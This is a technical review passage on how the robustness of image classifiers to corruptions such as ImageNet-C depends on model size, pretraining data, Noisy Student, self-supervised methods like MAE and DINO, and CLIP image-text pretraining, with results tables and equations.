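In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) varied the number of pretraining images and the training length independently. They pretrained ResNet-50 and ResNet-101x3 on subsets of ImageNet-21k with 1.28, 2.6, 5.2, 9 and 13 million images, using five training lengths for each subset, from 113,000 to 1.1 million steps of 1,024 images. They repeated the experiment on subsets of JFT and fine-tuned every model on ImageNet-1k.

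Training ResNet-101x3 on the largest subset for the longest time, instead of the smallest subset for the shortest time, lowered the error on the shifted test sets, which included ImageNet-C, by a relative 20% to 30%. Switching from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101x3, which has about 17 times as many parameters, lowered it by a relative 5% to 20%. The benefit of size generally grew with more data and longer training.

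The longest training made results worse on all but the full ImageNet-21k set. Djolonga and colleagues suspected overfitting, since 1.1 million steps amount to about 900 passes through 1.28 million images but only 88 through 13 million. This problem was much smaller on JFT. At a fixed training length, more data always increased the larger network's advantage over the smaller one, so the benefit doesn't come only from more computation.

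### Synthetic corruptions and other shifts

More training data and larger models helped on all the shifted sets, though least on one set of video frames. The effect of test resolution depended more on the set. Djolonga and colleagues tested each model at eight image widths from 64 to 768 pixels, and also tried FixRes, which briefly fine-tunes a network on images prepared as they will be at test time. Choosing the best width raised accuracy substantially on ImageNet-A and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual poses. On ImageNet-C, the best width was usually the one used in training, and FixRes rarely changed this. The ImageNet-C files are only 224 pixels wide, so enlarging them adds no detail.

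Djolonga and colleagues also concluded that scale improves performance under shift "disproportionately" compared with ImageNet accuracy. This is true in percentage points, but it doesn't establish effective robustness, because the ResNet line above also predicts a disproportionate gain. On that line, a rise in clean accuracy from 80% to 85% corresponds to a rise from 53% to 65% on corrupted images.

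Another of their analyses supports this reading for ImageNet-C. They sorted 39 models into 12 groups by training method and tested how well a simple classifier could identify a model's group from its ImageNet accuracy. Also giving the classifier a robustness score helped only a little. The most useful robustness scores came from video or newly collected images, rather than test sets derived from ImageNet, such as ImageNet-C.

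### Hashtags as labels

The largest labelled datasets of that period had noisy, unchecked labels. Facebook pretrained several ResNeXt-101 networks to predict the hashtags on about a billion Instagram images (3.5 billion in some papers), then fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1k. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, measured the corruption error of these networks and of an ordinary ResNeXt-101 with the same design as the smallest one. In the model names, 32 is the number of parallel filter groups and the second number is the width of each group.

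| Network | Pretraining | Clean accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | none | 79.3% | 66.6% | 91.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | hashtags | 82.2% | 51.7% | 65.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x16d | hashtags | 84.2% | 48.8% | 65.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x32d | hashtags | 85.1% | 47.0% | 63.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d | hashtags | 85.4% | 45.7% | 61.8% |

At a fixed model size, pretraining on hashtag images lowered mCE by 15 points and raised clean accuracy by 2.9 points. On the line for the 24 ImageNet-1k networks, that gain in clean accuracy predicts a fall in mCE of only about 8 points, so the pretraining seems to have added some effective robustness.

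Increasing model size reduced mCE by less than the gain in clean accuracy predicts. From the smallest hashtag model to the largest, which has 829 million parameters, clean accuracy rose by 3.2 points. That gain predicts a fall in mCE of about 10 points, but mCE fell by only 6.

Orhan attributed any difference between the two 32x8d networks to the training data. This attribution is too strong if their training recipes also differed. The hashtag models used brightness and contrast augmentation, which overlaps with two ImageNet-C corruptions.

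Later work on hashtag pretraining found less evidence of a special benefit, though on different test sets. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) reports inconclusive differences in robustness on three natural image sets, where ImageNet accuracy predicted the other results well across models and training methods. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that larger models and pretraining both help on tests including ImageNet-C, but its results for pretraining on ImageNet-R are mixed.

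### Noisy Student

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, replaced human labels on the extra images with a network's own predictions. The method has four steps:

1. Train a "teacher" network on the labelled ImageNet images.
2. Use the teacher, without any noise, to predict labels for JFT images, ignoring JFT's own labels.
3. Train a "student" of equal or greater size on both sets of images, with noise.
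4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

The noise consists of RandAugment, dropout and stochastic depth, which switches off whole layers at random. The researchers first used a separate network to select up to 130,000 JFT images per category that it classified with some confidence, then duplicated images in the categories that fell short. This gave 130 million images, 81 million of them unique.

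Their largest student, EfficientNet-L2, has 480 million parameters. Its results, with the same network trained on ImageNet alone for comparison, are:

| EfficientNet-L2 | Test image width | Accuracy on corrupted images | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k only | 224 | 62.6% | 47.5% |
| Noisy Student | 224 | 76.5% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet-1k only | 299 | 66.6% | 42.5% |
| Noisy Student | 299 | 77.8% | 28.3% |

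The 28.3% became the headline result, but it was measured on larger test images, which keep more detail, so only the 30.0% is comparable with the hashtag models' 45.7%. The rise in clean accuracy from 85.5% to 88.4% predicts a gain of about 8 points on corrupted images. The measured gain was 11 to 14 points, so some of it is probably effective robustness. This estimate is rough because the clean scores come from a version with extra high-resolution fine-tuning, which was not used in the robustness tests.

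RandAugment alone can't explain the gain, because the comparison network used it too. To find out what the noise contributed, Xie and colleagues trained a smaller network, EfficientNet-B5, as both teacher and student and removed the noise from the unlabelled images only:

| Training of EfficientNet-B5 | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
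| Noisy Student | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| without augmentation | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| without any of the noise | 83.2% | 84.3% |

With 130 million unlabelled images, the student gained 1.1 points over the network trained only on labelled data. Removing the noise cut that gain by about 0.8 points, leaving 0.3 from the unlabelled images alone. Noise added nearly as much with 1.3 million images (0.7 points). Increasing the number of images a hundredfold added about half a point, but this comparison is approximate because the runs with 1.3 million and 130 million images used different augmentation.

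Noise matters because the student learns from the teacher's full set of output probabilities, and a student that already matched them exactly would have nothing left to learn. When the teacher labels a clean image and the student sees a distorted version, the student has to learn to give the same answer for both. ImageNet-C tests something similar, so noise may account for even more of the gain there, but this is a guess because these comparisons measured only clean accuracy.

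### Why size and data interact

Noisy Student also showed that a small network soon stops benefiting from extra unlabelled images. EfficientNet-B4 reached 84.0% clean accuracy with all the unlabelled data and 83.9% with a sixteenth of it. Raising the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images during training from 1:1 to 3:1 did not improve B4's accuracy, but it raised the larger L2's from 86.7% to 87.4%.

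Kolesnikov and colleagues found the same pattern with labelled data. Larger ResNets helped little on ImageNet-1k and much more on the bigger datasets. ResNet-50x1 could do worse with JFT than with the smaller ImageNet-21k, so testing only that network might suggest that more data doesn't help. A plausible explanation is that a small network can't store all the useful information in a large dataset, and a large network memorizes a small dataset.

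This bears on the claim that model size matters far more than data. The joint fit of Zimmerli and colleagues simply adds the two effects, so it assumes that extra data is worth the same to every network. To allow for a difference, the equation needs a product term. With $D$ for the number of images and $M$ for the number of parameters,

$$\mathrm{acc} = a + b\log_{10} D + c\log_{10} M + d\,(\log_{10} D)(\log_{10} M)$$

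Tenfold more data then adds $b + d\log_{10} M$ points, which depends on network size. Leaving out the last term sets $d$ to zero.

The ResNet results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues cover every model size on every dataset, so they show how the effects of size and data depend on each other. The simpler equation, without the product term, leaves out this dependence. Fitted to these results, it gives a gain of 5.1 points of accuracy on corrupted images for a tenfold increase in data and 8.1 points for a tenfold increase in size. When each model is fitted separately, a tenfold increase in data adds 2.0 points for ResNet-50x1 and 7.9 points for ResNet-152x4. When each dataset is fitted separately, a tenfold increase in size adds 4.6 points with ImageNet-1k, 6.9 with ImageNet-21k and 12.7 with JFT.

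The pattern also holds for the relative accuracy drop. With JFT instead of ImageNet-1k, the drop shrinks from 39.9% to 35.1% for ResNet-50x1 and from 32.3% to 15.9% for ResNet-152x4.

The simpler equation at least gives a fair average when every model size is trained on every dataset. If some combinations are missing, as in the 36 models of Zimmerli and colleagues, the result also depends on which sizes were trained on which datasets.

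The interaction between model size and training data also appears on clean images. Moving from ImageNet-1k to JFT raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points for ResNet-50x1 and by 6.9 points for ResNet-152x4, and accuracy on corrupted images followed the fitted line. Zimmerli and colleagues point out that adding parameters increases the computation needed to run the finished network, whereas adding training data doesn't, which also matters when choosing between the two.

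## Self-supervised pretraining compared with other pretraining

The large datasets in the previous section all had labels of some kind, whereas self-supervised pretraining uses only the images. Some networks pretrained this way have very low corruption error, while others do worse than ordinary supervised networks of the same size.

### How networks learn without labels

Contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo v3 make two randomly altered copies, or views, of each picture. The network turns each view into a vector. Training pulls the two vectors from one picture together and pushes them away from the vectors of other pictures. If $z$ and $z^+$ are the vectors of the two views, $z_j$ are vectors from other pictures and $\tau$ is a constant, the loss is

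$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(z \cdot z^+/\tau)}{\exp(z \cdot z^+/\tau) + \sum_j \exp(z \cdot z_j/\tau)}$$

Contrastive pretraining usually alters pictures by cropping them, applying Gaussian blur and randomly changing colour, brightness and contrast. The loss rewards the network for giving similar vectors to sharp and blurred versions of the same picture, which should help on some ImageNet-C corruptions. But the usual recipes don't add noise, and pushing the vectors of different pictures apart may make the network sensitive to small differences.

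The evidence on contrastive methods is mixed. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) reports that contrastive models were more sensitive overall than supervised ones across the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) reports that they generally lost less accuracy in tests with shuffled patches and gamma distortion, which brightens or darkens a picture. Gamma distortion resembles the brightness changes used in contrastive training, which may explain part of the disagreement.

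Masked methods hide patches and train the network to fill them in. The masked autoencoder (MAE), from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), hides about three quarters of the patches and predicts their pixels. BEiT instead predicts a code for each hidden patch, which a separate network has assigned from a fixed vocabulary. For a set $M$ of hidden patches with true pixels $x_i$ and predicted pixels $\hat{x}_i$, MAE minimizes

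$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

To predict the hidden patches well, the network has to learn how the parts of a scene fit together, which could help when corruption destroys some of them. But apart from masking, MAE only crops and flips its training images, so it isn't trained to ignore noise or blur. Predicting exact pixels also trains it to attend to fine detail, which noise damages most. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) tested how well patch features identify regions of street scenes. MAE did worse than the other models under both fine and coarse noise, while a supervised ViT's performance did not drop under fine noise.

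*Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2022) reports that networks pretrained to remove noise, sharpen blurred images or restore resolution were generally more robust than networks pretrained to fill in missing patches.

The DINO family trains a student network to match a teacher of the same design. The teacher's weights $\theta_t$ are a running average of the student's weights $\theta_s$:

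$$\theta_t \leftarrow m\,\theta_t + (1-m)\,\theta_s$$

In DINOv3, $m$ is 0.999. The teacher processes two large crops of an image, and the student processes those and eight small ones. The student learns to match the teacher's output for a different crop of the same image, and this loss does not push apart the outputs for different images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a second loss, in which the student predicts the teacher's features for hidden patches. Those features can leave out fine detail that MAE has to reproduce. The DINO recipes also blur and recolour the crops, so some of their robustness may come from training on changes similar to the test corruptions.

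### Linear probes of nine large models

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT with 6.7 billion parameters and compared it with other large models. They tested every network with a linear probe, on both clean and corrupted images. The journal version that Siméoni and colleagues published in 2026 has the same scores:

| Model | Pretraining | Parameters (billions) | Clean accuracy | mCE | Effective robustness |
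|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | images only | 6.7 | 88.4% | 19.6% | +12 |
| PEcore | image-text | 1.9 | 89.3% | 22.7% | +7 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 1.1 | 87.3% | 24.1% | +11 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | copies several models | about 1 | 88.0% | 27.1% | +7 |
| AIMv2 | image-text | about 3 | 87.9% | 29.5% | +6 |
| SigLIP 2 | image-text | about 1 | 89.1% | 30.0% | +2 |
| Web-DINO | images only | 7 | 85.9% | 31.2% | +10 |
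| EVA-CLIP | image-text | 18 | 87.9% | 33.0% | +3 |
| Franca | images only | about 1 | 84.8% | 40.0% | +5 |

The models' mCEs don't follow their parameter counts. EVA-CLIP is by far the largest model and has the second-highest mCE. DINOv2 and Franca are about the same size, but their mCEs differ by 16 points. Clean accuracy tracks mCE somewhat better, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between high clean accuracy and low mCE. But SigLIP 2's mCE is 6 points higher than DINOv2's, even though SigLIP 2 is 1.8 points more accurate on clean images.

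The last column is a rough estimate, in points, from the line fitted earlier to 24 ImageNet-1k networks. The estimate assumes that the average error is mCE divided by 1.275, the ratio in the Noisy Student results. Most of these models are more accurate on clean images than any network used to fit the line, and none of those networks was a linear probe.

Subject to those limits, the three largest values all belong to image-only DINO-type models. Web-DINO has a high mCE mostly because its clean accuracy is low. DINOv3's mCE is 4.5 points lower than DINOv2's, and its higher clean accuracy alone predicts nearly 4 of those points.

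Siméoni and colleagues also list supervised networks pretrained on JFT, but give no ImageNet-C scores for them. Their comparison is therefore between image-only and image-text pretraining, and it can't show whether either is better than pretraining on labels.

### Curation, resolution and distillation

Siméoni and colleagues selected 1.689 billion training images from about 17 billion on Instagram by clustering similar images and sampling evenly across the clusters. They added images that resemble those in standard datasets, as well as public datasets including ImageNet. One training batch in ten contained only ImageNet-1k images. In shorter training runs, this mixture gave 87.2% clean accuracy and 72.8% on ObjectNet, a set of objects in unusual poses, compared with 84.8% and 70.3% for unselected images. They didn't run this comparison on ImageNet-C.

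Web-DINO scales the DINOv2 method to 7 billion parameters without curating the data, so it gives indirect evidence of how curation affects corruption error. Its mCE is 12 points higher than DINOv3's, and its lower clean accuracy predicts about 8 of those points. Curation may therefore reduce corruption error mainly by raising accuracy in general. But Web-DINO also lacks DINOv3's changes to the training recipe, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

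Test resolution is unlikely to have helped DINOv3 on corrupted images. Siméoni and colleagues gave every model 1,024 patches per image, so images were 448 pixels wide for models with 14-pixel patches and 512 for those with 16-pixel patches. ImageNet-C images are only 224 pixels wide, so each patch covers just 7 by 7 original pixels. Testing at higher resolution adds detail only to the clean photographs, many of which have larger originals. For example, going from 224 to 448 pixels raised the largest MAE model's clean accuracy from 86.9% to 87.8% but worsened its mCE from 33.8% to 36.8%.

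The large test images could still favour DINOv3 over the other models, because its training ended with an extra phase on crops of 512 and 768 pixels. A network trained on small images can do badly on large ones. When Siméoni and colleagues enlarged the test images from 256 to 512 pixels, the accuracy of a small supervised ConvNeXt fell from 87.3% to 83.0% on ImageNet with corrected labels. Any model in the table that trained only on smaller images may lose accuracy in a similar way.

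Distillation from a larger model can't explain DINOv3's score, because the 6.7-billion-parameter network had no larger teacher. AM-RADIOv2.5 was distilled from several models, including DINOv2 and CLIP. It is 0.7 points more accurate than DINOv2 on clean images, but its mCE is 3 points higher, so distilling DINOv2 along with other models did not preserve all of DINOv2's robustness.

DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in model size, training data and recipe, so the effects of these changes are confounded. The newer model has six times as many parameters and roughly ten times as many training images, and it trained for longer. Gram anchoring, the main new technique in DINOv3, keeps the similarities between an image's patches close to those from an earlier stage of training. It is an unlikely source of the gain on classification because it left clean accuracy almost unchanged (88.2% before, 88.0% after),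 although there is no ImageNet-C score from before it was applied.

### Probes at equal model size

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, compared model families at one size, 307 million parameters. That removes size as an explanation, although the training data still differ. These are linear-probe accuracies on CIFAR-10 and on three of its corrupted versions:

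| Model | Clean | Contrast | Motion blur | Speckle noise | Gain from the best probe location, speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 94.9% | 90.2% | 79.5% | 74.5% | +3.5 |
| DINOv2 | 99.0% | 96.1% | 87.4% | 85.3% | +2.0 |
| DINOv3 | 98.8% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 88.4% | +0.5 |
| AIMv2 | 98.1% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 76.2% | +4.4 |

AIMv2 is less than a point behind DINOv3 on clean images and equal to it on motion blur, but 12 points behind on speckle noise. This fits AIMv2's higher mCE on ImageNet-C and suggests that the DINO models' advantage on that benchmark doesn't come only from size or large test images.

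The last column shows how much useful information inside the network a probe on its final output can miss. Odonnat and colleagues probed every layer at several positions. They also trained classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 features and tested them on five corruption types at three severities. As corruption grew stronger, the best location moved earlier in the network and its accuracy gain over the final output increased. They picked the best location by its test accuracy, so these gains are upper limits. The four models rank the same on speckle noise with or without the gains.

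### Fine-tuned models against supervised ViTs

MAE's developers made a closer comparison with supervised training. They pretrained ViTs on ImageNet-1k without labels, fine-tuned them with labels, and compared them with ViTs of the same size trained with labels from the start. All the results here are for images 224 pixels wide:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | Effective robustness |
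|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | MAE, then fine-tuning | 83.6% | 51.7% | −1 |
| ViT-B | supervised only | 82.3% | 45.8% | +7 |
| ViT-L | MAE, then fine-tuning | 85.9% | 41.8% | +1 |
| ViT-L | supervised only | 82.6% | 42.3% | +9 |
| ViT-H | MAE, then fine-tuning | 86.9% | 33.8% | +5 |
| ViT-H | supervised only | 83.1% | 41.3% | +9 |

MAE is less robust to corruption than supervised training at the smallest size, about the same at the middle size and 7.5 points better at the largest. But its lead in clean accuracy also grows with size, from 1.3 to 3.8 points. At equal clean accuracy, the supervised networks are more robust at every size.

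MAE therefore helps by letting large ViTs keep improving on 1.28 million images. From ViT-B to ViT-H, mCE falls by 18 points with MAE and by 4.5 without it. More labelled data had a similar effect in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' comparison of ResNets and ViTs. The lower effective robustness may come from the mild augmentation in MAE's pretraining. The network is trained on strong distortions only during a short fine-tuning period, while the supervised networks are trained on them throughout.

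Other groups' results for MAE agree closely. The mCE of a fine-tuned ViT-B is 51.6% in *MultiMAE* (2022) and 52.3% in *Correlational Image Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2023). *MultiMAE* also compares several kinds of pretraining for this one network:

| Pretraining of ViT-B | Clean accuracy | mCE | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 81.8% | 49.7% | +5 |
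| DINO | 83.1% | 45.5% | +5 |
| MoCo v3 | 82.8% | 46.2% | +5 |
| MAE | 83.3% | 51.6% | 0 |
| MultiMAE | 83.3% | 49.1% | +2 |

MultiMAE extends MAE by also reconstructing depth and object regions. DINO and MoCo v3, which compare altered views of the same image, have an mCE 5 to 6 points lower than MAE's at almost the same clean accuracy. A plausible reason is that they train on blurred and recoloured views, but the methods also differ in other ways. After accounting for clean accuracy, neither DINO nor MoCo v3 is more robust than the supervised network. The large effective robustness of DINOv2 and DINOv3 therefore probably comes more from their data and scale than from the DINO training signal alone.

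Not all models pretrained with masked prediction share MAE's weakness. BEiTv2, which predicts codes instead of pixels, had the lowest mCE among the released models with clean accuracy near 86%.

### Self-supervision as an extra task

Self-supervision can also accompany ordinary training instead of preceding it. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network to name the object in an image and, at the same time, to tell whether the image had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The two losses add up:

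$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{rotation}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rotation task. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy improved by 8.9% on contrast and shot noise and by 4.2% on frost, and it fell slightly on JPEG compression, the only type that got worse. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so these gains are effective robustness. Turning an image also doesn't resemble any of the test corruptions, which makes this better evidence for self-supervision itself than a method that blurs its training images.

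Adding a self-supervised loss to adversarial training also helped a little. In *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021), it raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 78.4% to 79.2% or 80.2%, depending on the variant. Both experiments used small images, so the gain may not be the same size on ImageNet.

### Stable labels and unstable features

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured changes in the features themselves. They tested four CLIP and two DINOv2 models on nine kinds of image edit, such as JPEG compression, fog and defocus blur. Each model turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, which they scaled to length 1. Their main measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all edited versions of an image. The radius is 0 if the edits leave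 the embedding unchanged and 1 if they scatter the embeddings evenly in all directions.

They concluded that the models generally lack robustness. Neither DINOv2 nor CLIP was consistently steadier. At the same size, DINOv2 was steadier than CLIP under JPEG compression (0.038 against 0.084, where lower is steadier) but less steady under defocus blur (0.146 against 0.108). The larger DINOv2 model was steadier than the smaller one, but larger CLIP models were generally less steady than smaller ones. ViTs were steadier than ResNets of similar size.

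Yet a linear classifier on the largest DINOv2 model, with 86.6% clean accuracy, lost only 0.2 points under contrast changes and at most 4.4 points, under defocus blur. This is compatible with moving features because of how a linear classifier works. It gives category $c$ the score $w_c \cdot z + b_c$, where $z$ is the embedding and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are learned. If an edit shifts the embedding by $\delta$, the predicted category $a$ stays the same as long as, for every other category $c$,

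$$(w_a - w_c)\cdot(z + \delta) + b_a - b_c > 0$$

The shift changes the predicted label only if its component along some difference $w_a - w_c$ is large enough to overcome the winning category's lead. With 1,000 categories, at most 999 of these differences are independent, so the largest DINOv2 embedding, which has 1,536 dimensions, can move in at least 537 independent directions without affecting any label.

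Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the classifier uses only the first. If an edit moves the embedding from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, −0.6), the radius is 0.6, four times the radius that defocus blur caused in DINOv2, but the predicted label doesn't change.

Accuracy on edited images fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so some of the shifts that Liu, Jiang and colleagues measured were in directions that matter for labels. A CLIP model that chose categories by comparing images with written descriptions lost more accuracy than the DINOv2 probe, falling by up to 9.4 points under glass blur from a clean accuracy of 68.4%. The two classifiers differ in both network and method, so this comparison doesn't show which caused the gap.

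Shifts in an image's embedding under corruption matter more when there is no trained classifier to ignore part of the shift, as when a search tool finds similar pictures by comparing embeddings directly. Depth estimates based on the embeddings also got worse. Liu, Jiang and colleagues reduced the shifts by fine-tuning a CLIP model on 20,000 ImageNet images to bring the embeddings of JPEG-compressed images closer to those of the originals. Accuracy on clean images stayed nearly the same.

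## Image-text pretraining on web data and the effect of fine-tuning

Image-text models can classify pictures without any training on the categories in question. CLIP has an image network $f$ and a text network $g$. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned web images, so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture $x$, a user writes a caption $t_c$ for each category, such as "a photo of a goldfinch", and CLIP chooses the category with the closest caption:

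$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_c)\big)$$

This is called zero-shot classification. The standard version uses 80 captions per category and averages their vectors.

### Zero-shot CLIP on natural and synthetic shifts

CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which tested it on seven natural image sets, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and two sets of video frames. Zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these sets by up to 75%. A linear probe trained on CLIP's features for ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven sets fell slightly, and nearly all the effective robustness disappeared.

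The training images seem to matter more than the captions. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness gains on natural distribution shifts. The main cause was the diversity of the training images. The size of the training set, the contrastive loss and the use of language in training or testing contributed little or nothing.

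None of the seven sets contains artificial noise, blur or compression. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) covers these corruptions with ImageNet-C, and adds two other synthetic test sets and a range of adversarial attacks. Across these tests, zero-shot CLIP did 11.8% worse on average than standard ImageNet models of the same architecture. CLIP also had lower clean accuracy, at 59.9% for its ResNet-50 against 76.1% for the standard one. After allowing for this difference, the paper found the two groups' effective robustness comparable.

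Results for ImageNet-C alone are available from Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. All six rows here are ViT-B/16 models. The last column is effective robustness in points, calculated from the line fitted earlier to 24 ImageNet-1k networks:

| Pretraining data | Training on ImageNet-1k | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Effective robustness |
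|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | from scratch, strong augmentation | 79.2% | 56.0% | +6 |
| ImageNet-21k, strong augmentation | fine-tuned | 84.5% | 66.5% | +4 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | none (zero-shot) | 64.4% | 38.2% | +12 |
| LAION-2B | none (zero-shot) | 70.2% | 43.0% | +9 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | fine-tuned | 85.3% | 62.6% | −2 |
| LAION-2B | fine-tuned | 85.5% | 63.0% | −2 |

The zero-shot models lose less accuracy than expected, but their accuracy on corrupted images is 13 to 18 points lower than that of a ViT-B/16 trained without web data. Their effective robustness is uncertain because estimating it requires extending the line well below the data it was fitted to. The extension is probably roughly correct, since AlexNet lies only about 3 points above it.

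Fine-tuning on ImageNet removes the effective robustness on corrupted images too, but it raises accuracy on them by 20 to 24 points. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet brought no such gain on the natural sets. A likely reason is that ImageNet-C consists of corrupted ImageNet photographs, so what a network learns about ImageNet still applies.

### One design, different web data

The survey by Wang and colleagues includes ViTs pretrained on LAION-2B or on OpenAI's pairs and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Some had an intermediate round of fine-tuning on ImageNet-12k, a large labelled subset of ImageNet-21k. The table gives mCE, with clean accuracy in brackets:

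| Pretraining data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 50.3% (85.2%) | 48.3% (86.3%) | 39.8% (87.2%) |
| LAION-2B, then ImageNet-12k | 46.0% (85.8%) | 40.0% (86.8%) | 35.8% (88.0%) |
| OpenAI's pairs | 50.7% (85.1%) | 38.7% (87.6%) | not tested |
| OpenAI's pairs, then ImageNet-12k | 46.8% (85.6%) | 35.2% (88.0%) | not tested |

ViT-L/14 has an mCE almost 10 points lower when pretrained on OpenAI's image-text pairs than on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many pairs. The difference in clean accuracy predicts less than half of this gap. For ViT-B/16, the two datasets give practically equal results. The smaller network should also have benefited if OpenAI's images were simply better for corruption robustness.

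One explanation is that only the larger network has enough capacity to benefit from whatever distinguishes OpenAI's images. Another is that the LAION-2B result for ViT-L/14 is faulty, since that model is only 2 points better than the ViT-B/16 despite having 3.5 times as many parameters. A preprocessing mismatch like the one that lowered BiT's scores could cause this. Wang and colleagues concluded that more pretraining data doesn't necessarily bring more robustness. Their results support that, but don't show which property of the images matters instead.

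Other evidence suggests that the choice of training images affects corruption robustness in particular. Zimmerli and colleagues compared four CLIP ViT-L/14 models trained on different web collections. On ImageNet-C, the models' results differed more as corruption severity rose. On the paintings and sketches of ImageNet-R, all four had similar attack success rates, from 6.3% to 9.5%.

The intermediate fine-tuning on ImageNet-12k lowered mCE by 3.5 to 8.3 points in every pair. It raised clean accuracy by at most 0.8 points, so most of the mCE improvement is effective robustness. The extra step adds millions of labelled images, and the network adapts to a broad dataset before a narrower one.

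Even so, the effective robustness of the ten networks in the table ranges from −5 to +1 points. In the same survey, a supervised ViT-L/16 pretrained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k has an mCE of 39.7% at only 84.4% clean accuracy, almost 7 points above the line. Hwang and colleagues found the same ordering for ViT-B/16 and attributed the supervised model's lead on ImageNet-C to its augmentation, which includes changes in brightness and contrast. The low mCEs of fine-tuned image-text models therefore come from their high clean accuracy, and labelled pretraining with strong augmentation does at least as well at equal clean accuracy.

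### One dataset, different designs

OpenAI released CLIP models with several image networks, all trained on the same image-text pairs. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) compared them zero-shot in six settings: driving scenes, food photographs, industrial parts, medical images, faces and satellite pictures. For each setting, GPT-4o chose suitable corruptions from a fixed list. The results aren't comparable with ImageNet-C because the list includes rotations and flips as well as noise, blur and contrast.

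These are averages over the six settings. The corruption errors are relative to those of the baseline ViT-L/14:

| Image network | Clean accuracy | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68% | 1.40 |
| ResNet-101 | 69% | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/32 | 73% | 1.21 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74% | 1.18 |
| ViT-L/14, baseline | 76% | 1.00 |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | 79% | 0.91 |
| ViT-L/14 with QuickGELU | 80% | 0.87 |

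The design clearly matters when the data stay fixed, but the models rank in exactly the same order by corruption error as by clean accuracy. Results differ greatly between the six settings, which the averages don't show. For example, ViT-B/32 beats ViT-B/16 in three of them and beats the baseline ViT-L/14 on driving scenes.

Koddenbrock and colleagues credited the activation function QuickGELU with part of the best model's lead. A simpler explanation is that their "baseline" may be the same weights run with the wrong activation function. When they compared CLIP with other model families, their CLIP ViT-L/14 had nearly the same clean accuracy as the QuickGELU version in all six settings, and its accuracy differed from the baseline's.

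In two other comparisons, corruption robustness also depended on the image network. *Do Vision-Language Foundational models show Robust Visual Perception?* (2024) reports that the ResNet version of CLIP lost considerably more accuracy than the ViT version on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes a study by Tu and colleagues of 84 CLIP models, in which the image network's architecture strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

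### Has web data already shown these corruptions?

The web contains many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. If a model has trained on them, a good score on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity rather than an ability to handle new kinds of damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argued that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for web-trained models, and they built a replacement with six deliberately artificial distortions:

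- **Mosaic:** small tiles, each replaced by another photograph of similar average colour.
- **Glitched:** horizontally displaced blocks and shifted colour channels.
- **Vertical lines:** the picture redrawn as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes:** hundreds of overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers:** small patches of other photographs scattered over the picture.
- **Luminance checkerboard:** a grid of alternately brightened and darkened cells.

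Each distortion has five intensities. The images come from the ImageNet validation set, sorted into 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing is right about 6% of the time.

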